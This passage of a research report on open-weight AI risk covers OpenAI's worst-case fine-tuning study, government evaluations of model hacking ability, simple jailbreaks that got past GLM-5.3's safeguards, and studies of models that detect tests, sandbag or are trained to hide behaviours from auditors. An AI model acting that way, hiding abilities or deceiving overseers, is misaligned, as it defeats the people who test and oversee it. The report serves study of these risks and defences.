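Now suppose a rival will publish an equal model four months later. Keeping the first model private then protects hospitals for only those four months. If risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance of an attack if the developer doesn't publish is 4/12 of 3% plus 8/12 of 5%, or about 4.3%. The chance if it does publish is still 5%, so the marginal risk falls to about 0.7 points, a third of the earlier figure.

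| What happens if the developer does not publish | Chance of an attack without publication | Chance with publication | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the model private and no rival publishes one | 3% | 5% | 2 points |
| It sells access through an API, which some attackers abuse | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| It keeps the model private and a rival publishes an equal one after four months | 4.3% | 5% | 0.7 points |

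The developer will rarely be sure whether its rival will publish. If it thinks the chance is even, the marginal risk is the average of 2 and 0.7, or about 1.3 points. The marginal risk falls as that chance rises, so developers who want to publish have a reason to overestimate how soon others will do so. Zhang, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

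### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI's tests before it published gpt-oss in August 2025 are the most detailed public attempt by a developer to estimate the marginal risk of its own weights. Earlier developers had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence of what happens after somebody removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead simulated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version of the larger gpt-oss model that refused almost nothing, then trained it further in biology and in hacking.

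The altered model improved substantially in biology. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other internal tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. The altered model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

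The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model scored slightly higher on professional-level competition problems, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on these problems. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but the number would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. In simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

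Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing the gpt-oss weights might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was possible. They did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. But their training sets were small and their tools basic, so a real attacker might have got more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging a release it wanted to make. Even so, it published enough detail for others to see these weaknesses, and testing a model deliberately made more dangerous is clearly better than counting refusals.

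The result applies to one model at one time. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. An equally capable open-weight model cannot rely on such safeguards. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. Missing them is worse for an open-weight release, because the developer can't correct the mistake afterwards.

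### How far open models trail in hacking

Hacking has become the best-measured of the serious risks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in this area. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. These figures are close to the lag in general capabilities, and they indicate how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download abilities that only closed models now offer.

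AISI measured the gap in two ways. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few networks.

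Price also affects the risk, since a cheaper model lets an attacker make more attempts. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less capable on "The Last Ones".

That month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and well behind those of newer closed models (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). In one test, CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and scored how far each got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards for these tests.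 With the safeguards on, ordinary customers would have got less help from those models, so the gap in what attackers can actually use is smaller than the scores suggest.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, but never refused when asked to carry out the technical work of developing an attack. On sensitive questions in biology, it complied more often than American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the biology result is weak evidence of how much an attacker would gain. CAISI also warned that people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks.

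Later models improved quickly. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On the Chrome test, however, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

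In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The safeguards were still weak afterwards. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models (*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 refused no requests for similar technical work. Barry estimates for Epoch AI that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the leading closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

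AISI's newest results, published on 8 December, are for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that it took over a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, while Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users, did so in two of ten. One extra success in ten is too few to show that either model is better. Moonshot published the weights about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which fits AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and a successful attack cost about $42.

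None of these simulated networks had human defenders, and AISI says the results do not necessarily show that a model could compromise a well-defended network. The results are better evidence about the many small organisations with poor security. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 broke into AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had done so. Martin says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

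### Misuse in 2026

Attackers used AI in 2026. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which attackers reached subscriber records and planted malicious files on three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked the intrusion to a tool called CyberStrikeAI. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's security teams found a system that attacked known flaws without human input. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec described an AI agent that takes over models left exposed online, then uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

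These incidents don't settle how much risk published weights add. For that, investigators would have to identify the model behind an attack and show that the attackers could not have done as well with a closed model, a stolen account or older tools. Well-documented cases of this kind are hard to find for hacking in 2026. The evidence is stronger for fake sexual imagery. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could already point to real victims of open models. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-made intimate images as a well-documented harm, but say there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe it is.

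Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has long defended open models, took the lack of visible damage as a sign that the warnings were exaggerated. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". A run of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert writes that the argument largely stands, but admits to being nervous about it now and says that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs.

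Lambert's evidence counts against the most alarming predictions, because a collapse of public infrastructure would be obvious whichever model caused it. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in crime. Companies that run closed models can see and report some of the abuse, but nobody monitors a model running on a criminal's own machine. Records of misuse will therefore tend to undercount open-weight models. A few months is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for investigators to trace it.

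An experiment with GLM-5.3 shows what such a tool could do. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six recent versions of the Firefox browser. With about $1,000 of computing, it produced an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious website. Lambert points out that finding the flaw is only one stage of a crime, since a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. But finding the flaw used to require rare skills.

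### When many releases each add a little

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small steps add up, as they did over the stages of GPT-2's release. To use invented numbers again, if regulators allowed any model that added less than half a percentage point to the annual chance of a major attack, ten models that added 0.4 points each would all pass, and together they would add 4 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case successive open-weight releases reach a dangerous level "even without any clear step change improvements".

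Something like this happened in 2026. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 through the same simulated network and completed it once. Less than four months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. Each model was a moderate advance on the one before, but an assessor comparing K3.1 Pro with the open-weight models of early 2026 would have found a large change.

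The worked example has a related flaw. If the rival does publish after four months, the first developer's release adds 0.7 points, and the rival's adds nothing because an equal model is already public. But together the two releases raise the chance of an attack from 3% to 5%. About 1.3 points of that increase are missing from both developers' assessments, and each developer can truthfully say that holding back alone would have achieved little.

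Defenders of the framework answer that protection improves too. Kapoor and colleagues require assessors to anticipate new defences, including ones that open models make possible, so risks measured in different years can't simply be added together. A model that finds a thousand flaws is much less dangerous after people have fixed them. Lambert expects a difficult period, but he also trusts people to patch the most urgent problems as they appear. Kapoor and colleagues don't present the framework as a complete rule for deciding on releases. They say it has no way to weigh risks against benefits and misses dangers nobody has yet thought of.

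The answer is reasonable for software if repairs keep pace. The Firefox experiment shows that they sometimes don't, since the attacker got the necessary clue from the fix. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall is a separate dispute. The answer is weaker in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software, and new vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop than a software patch.

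Assessors could reduce the problem by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals. They would then need a limit on absolute risk. If only one developer observed the limit, it would give up the benefits of publishing while attackers could still use its rivals' models, so the limit makes most sense as a rule for all developers. Marginal risk is a more useful measure for a single company that cannot influence the others.

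## Reducing danger before weights are published

A developer can publish a filter for dangerous requests along with open weights, but whoever downloads the weights decides whether to run the filter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such tools valuable but trivial to disable. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat control over a model's capabilities as a goal in its own right. It distinguishes controls on the training data, the training process and the system around the finished model. Once the weights are public, a developer can rely only on the first two.

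Refusal training changes the weights, but users can remove it because it mostly suppresses knowledge that remains in the weights. Even a company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data can undo the refusal training by accident. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal harder.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

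The argument for filtering training data is that an attacker cannot unlock knowledge a model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The stronger version discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the main dataset and 9% of the data for a final training phase. The weaker version was less strict in the final phase, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This roughly halved the amount of data discarded from that phase. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

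To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, while guessing among four options should score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent net loss of ability outside biology.

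O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this better than any others in the study, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is still not much work, because anyone equipped to run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be scarcer. Their harmless stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would require rarer expertise. This would hinder a lone attacker, but one group could overcome the obstacle for everyone, as with refusals.

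Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such documents could read them without a model's help. But human experts search the literature better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, a filtered model would also be worse at finding the right document.

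The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, could not hold a conversation and answered only factual questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about practical laboratory help. Casper and colleagues note that filtering proved ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, citing the worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it, which makes it hard to explain why the results differ.

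### Training a model to resist changes

A developer can also suppress dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful examples no longer produce their usual internal activity, while activity on ordinary text stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well against people who only typed questions, but circuit breaking failed much sooner under further training, even on harmless text unrelated to biology.

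Inventors of such defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The defences probably fail because they suppress knowledge without erasing it.

Circuit breaking is still useful alongside filtering because it made models worse at using a dangerous passage supplied to them, which filtering could not do. The two methods together also resisted several attacks better than either alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents.

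O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, which often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology vocabulary to guess better.

### Putting risky skills in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from everybody, including people with good reasons to want it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or a malicious actor design a pathogen. A developer could train one filtered model for the public and one complete model for vetted users, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive.

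*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes a way to produce models with and without knowledge of sensitive subjects from a single training run. For each sensitive subject, the method adds a module, a small group of extra artificial neurons in every layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. The training program updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes, so the module stores most of what the model learns from that text. On ordinary text, the program occasionally switches on a random module so that the model performs well on general topics with or without it. Deleting a module after training removes most of the model's knowledge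 of that subject.

Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories with a tiny model. They then trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, plus small amounts of text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Averaged over five combinations of subjects, deleting modules worked nearly as well as filtering the material out of the training data. Performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Deletion also withstood hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while a conventional method for making a finished model forget lost nearly all its effect.

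The method even beat filtering when half the training data had no labels. A filter misses dangerous text that nobody has labelled, but the modular model still stores much of what it learns from such text in the right module. This could be valuable because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a subject set the larger models back further relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, and an attacker cares about absolute ability. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to what the models could help somebody do. The researchers have not yet worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions,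 and Anthropic has not used the method in its products.

The original purpose was to let one hosted model serve users with different levels of trust. For an open release, a developer could publish the model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete version through its own servers. It would have to guard the withheld modules as carefully as a closed model, because a leak would let anyone with a copy restore the missing skills. In a July 2026 statement opposing a ban on open weights, Anthropic named this research as a possible way to make open weights safer and called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models.

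### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a form of filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. During training, it found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

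It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
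| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Developers seldom publish such a comparison. It is good evidence that the removed material contributed to the model's hacking ability, but the contribution was small. The unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. That fraction slightly understates the effect, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. The released model failed 19% of the tasks, twice as many as the unfiltered version. AISI's later tests showed that the released model is still a very capable hacking tool.

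Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering came late and could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. A model filtered from the beginning might have lost more hacking ability. The result therefore doesn't show that filtering is useless against hacking.

The comparison also covers only the model as released, so it doesn't show how long the reduction would last. Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on security material might recover the lost points cheaply. Filtering probably did little harm to ordinary programming skills, since K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, but confirming this would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test. Outsiders can run the released model on public tests such as ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws that the US standards agency NIST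 used to test Kimi K3, but they would need the unfiltered version to repeat Moonshot's comparison.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This argument from marginal risk sets a low bar, because a developer could meet it and still publish weights that can do whatever closed models could do a few months earlier.

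### Why biology may be easier than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. The details of a laboratory technique appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. But a model needs no special facts to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, and it can learn such behaviour from almost anywhere in its training data. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate.

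Hacking requires some specialist facts, but it also draws on skills that every programmer uses, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashes. Removing those skills would ruin a model as a coding assistant. Removing only the security material would still make the model less useful to people who repair flaws, because they must understand a flaw much as an attacker does. Helpful and harmful knowledge overlap in biology too, as the vaccine example shows, but most people who use a language model never ask it about specialist virology, while coding is one of the main things developers sell.

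The results so far fit this explanation. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance on the harder biology test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved four-fifths of its hacking tasks. But the two experiments differ in almost every other respect. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of small models from the start and tested them on factual questions, while Moonshot filtered a huge model's data late in training and tested the model on practical tasks.

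Roland and colleagues did remove cybersecurity and virology by the same method, and their averages show strong removal across the subjects, which is some evidence against a sharp divide. But a model that is bad at predicting cybersecurity articles can still be able to find a flaw in a program. Casper and colleagues treat the question as open for skills as closely linked as attack and defence. A better experiment would filter both subjects out of one large model from the start, then test it on practical tasks in each.

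### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, which they group by stage in the life of a model.

| Stage | What researchers still need to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter many languages, images and larger datasets; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
| Training against tampering | How to make forgetting last; how to plant false beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful documents |
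| Testing for tampering | Which standard tests to use; which changes represent the worst case; how to find the strongest attacks and defences; how to check thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | Whether attackers can rebuild parts of a model kept on a server; how to make split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing models after release | How to make identifying marks survive changes; how to trace a model's ancestry at scale; how to prove what training a model received |

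The most direct threat to filtering is that dangerous abilities may emerge from harmless data. If larger models can infer missing facts from what remains, filtering will work less well as models grow. The modular experiments suggest the opposite, but only for models of up to 5 billion parameters. Outsiders must also trust a developer's account of what it removed. Proof of training would help with this, but it currently requires far too much computation for large models.

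Developers had reported little work on most of these problems by October 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of that year's most downloaded families of language models. The developers of six families mentioned selecting data for safety, often in a few sentences, and none mentioned training against tampering. Only gpt-oss came with tests of deliberate tampering. Developers may have done more than they reported, but Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to develop these defences.

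### A framework for developers

In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai set out how a company should prepare an open release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt an earlier framework, many of whose measures assumed that developers could still monitor users or withdraw a model. The main steps are:

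1. Before training, filter out hazardous material and estimate how much more dangerous the model would become if somebody stripped its safeguards. The gap tends to grow with the size of the model.
2. After the main training, add defences against tampering, without relying on any single one.
3. Before release, give auditors full access to the weights, simulate hostile fine-tuning and compare the results with what existing tools can do. Repeat the affected tests after any material change to the model.
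4. Publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for altered copies, restrict or stage the release if it is tolerable only with further measures, and suspend the release if the model crosses a red line.
5. After release, watch for dangerous altered copies and share warnings with the sites that host them.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one, because skilled users can extract more from it than the developer's own tests reveal. This is sensible, but they don't say how much lower the level should be. They want developers to make an overall judgement based on the setting in which the model is used, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification and how well society could cope. Two careful companies could therefore reach different decisions about the same model. A published model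 is also available in every country, so a developer would have to consider the countries least able to cope.

The framework cites Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because vetted security partners examined the model before the company published its weights. But Tse and colleagues recommend that developers judge a model by what it can do without its safeguards. By that standard, GLM-5.3's refusals, which proved easy to bypass, should have counted for very little in the decision to publish.

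## Openness as a way to make AI safer

Filters, removable modules and release tests are meant to limit the harm that published weights could do. Many researchers and companies believe that publishing weights can also make AI safer. They argue that outsiders will find faults the developer missed, that defenders need capable models they can adapt, and that society shouldn't depend on a few companies whose systems may fail or be abused by their managers. Each claim needs its own evidence, since one could be true and the others false.

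### The 2023 joint statement and the Columbia Convening

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated an open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It accepted that malicious people can abuse open models, but argued that they can abuse proprietary technology too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called openness "an antidote, not a poison". The letter has 1,821 signatories, including the security specialist Bruce Schneier, the journalist Maria Ressa, and people at Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face.

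The statement called for more independent research, better tools for regulators to monitor large AI systems, and lower barriers for new companies. It also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power, but it presented this mainly as a threat to competition and innovation. It said almost nothing about defenders, and it gave no examples to support its claim that scrutiny makes technology safer.

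The first Columbia Convening, in February 2024, produced a framework for describing openness in the different parts of an AI system, according to Columbia's Institute of Global Politics. More than 45 experts met in San Francisco that November for the second, which was about openness and safety. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* reports that they doubted that any model could be safe in every setting, and wanted definitions of harm to cover warfare and unfair benefits systems as well as risks to companies.

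*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the published proceedings, is more practical than the 2023 statement and more explicit about what is missing. It found few safety tests that cover several languages or handle images and sound, and limited defences for AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Publishing weights does not by itself make a product safe, because companies that build on an open model often have to assemble their own safeguards, whereas most closed services include some.

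### What researchers can do with weights

One argument is that publishing a model's weights makes AI safer by allowing outside scrutiny. People with different skills and interests can examine the model, and some of them will find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to report. Somebody can then repair these faults or warn users, who can work around them or choose another model.

Researchers can also study a closed model through its developer's service, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles. Companies alter hosted models, sometimes without announcing it, and eventually retire them. Scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody can now repeat the test on those versions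 of GPT-3.5. A service also surrounds the model with hidden instructions, filters and other tools, so a researcher can't tell which part caused an answer. Finally, a chat service returns only text, without the probabilities the model gave to other answers. Those probabilities would help a doctor judge how far to trust a suggested diagnosis.

Weights also let researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and calculate gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. By asking questions, the auditor can only find examples of pandering or fail to find any. If the model's activations did not reveal whether a user was conservative or liberal,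 that would be much stronger evidence that it treats both alike than a failure to find examples. The table combines the paper's conclusions with those of Michaelov and colleagues.

| What a researcher wants to do | With a typical hosted service | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a model can do something | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test on the same model years later | Only if the company keeps that version available | Yes, with a saved copy |
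| Separate the model's behaviour from the effect of filters | No reliable way | Yes |
| Study activations | No | Yes |
| Use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures | No | Yes |
| Retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities | Only if the company offers fine-tuning | Yes |
| Trace a behaviour to the training data | No | Only if the developer also publishes the data |

### Faults that outsiders found

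The security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, sometimes adding irrelevant details about the customer. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such details, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused these results. The company could not establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. DeepSeek had published the weights ten months earlier, so a fault like this can go unnoticed for months even in a popular model.

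Other researchers have used open models to study whether AI behaves differently when it is being tested, which would make safety tests misleading. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell test conversations from real ones better than chance, though none did it as well as people. In another experiment, 35 models complied with harmful requests 18% of the time on average. This fell to 13.2% when the models were told in the prompt that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told the situation was real, so they weren't behaving better only when told they would be graded.

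Nayan and colleagues could have done those experiments through a service, but they needed the weights to look for the cause. Working mainly with two small Google models, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise test prompts from the model's activations. The probe still worked after they reworded the prompts so much that the model's own answers were worse than chance. Altering the activations directly changed the model's behaviour on three tasks.

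*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar internal signal in six models, although the models hardly ever mentioned that they might be in a test. Because Olmo 3's checkpoints are published, the researchers could see that the signal was present before the model learned to follow instructions and became clearer afterwards. However, the probes compared only one collection of ordinary chats with one set of test questions, and Nayan and colleagues cite evidence that such probes mostly detect a prompt's format.

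### Access without publication

Researchers need deep access for this work, but they don't all need their own copy of the weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep a model on its servers and let auditors run almost any analysis there, or invite them to work in a secure room on its premises. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. On this view, the need for scrutiny is a better reason to give auditors a right of access than to publish the weights.

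Developers have strong reasons to limit outside auditors' access to their models unless the law requires it. In 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that had gone much beyond asking it questions and reading its answers. Publishing a model lets outsiders examine it without the developer's permission. Tse and colleagues point out that this extends oversight to regulators, civil society and companies that build on the model. Few people would have expected a request for a payment website in Tibet to reveal a fault, and an official audit with a fixed list of tests might well have missed it.

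Researchers can also learn about closed models by studying open ones, but so can attackers. People developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on the closed ones. The argument for opening models to scrutiny is therefore strongest for models that would do little harm in the wrong hands. For the most dangerous models, giving independent auditors a legal right of access would provide much of the benefit with less risk.

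### Why weights are harder to read than code

Supporters of open weights often compare them with open-source software, which runs much of the internet. In July 2026, during a dispute over Chinese models, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open-source software had shown that transparency could be more secure than secrecy, and that AI safety might likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

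Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read. Someone who notices a missing password check can show where it belongs, explain the danger and propose a correction. Weights can't be reviewed this way, because training spreads a behaviour across a great many numbers. Nobody could read through Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and find the ones that make it flatter people. CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1's fault by sending it 30,250 prompts. Repairs are also less certain, because retraining a model on examples of a fault can leave the underlying problem in place or create new ones.

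In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how much access to a model's internals helps an investigator find hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 such behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text. Tools that used the model's activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

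Access to the weights was still useful in this experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues made their test models from open-weight models, and an ordinary chat service doesn't let users give a model raw text to continue. But a developer could offer that option without publishing the weights.

Human investigators have struggled as well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run with the UK AI Security Institute, in which a team had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities. With access to the models' activations, the team judged one of the five correctly. When the team could also train the models, it judged two correctly, which is no better than guessing. Opponents had designed the models to mislead the team, so accidental faults may be easier to find.

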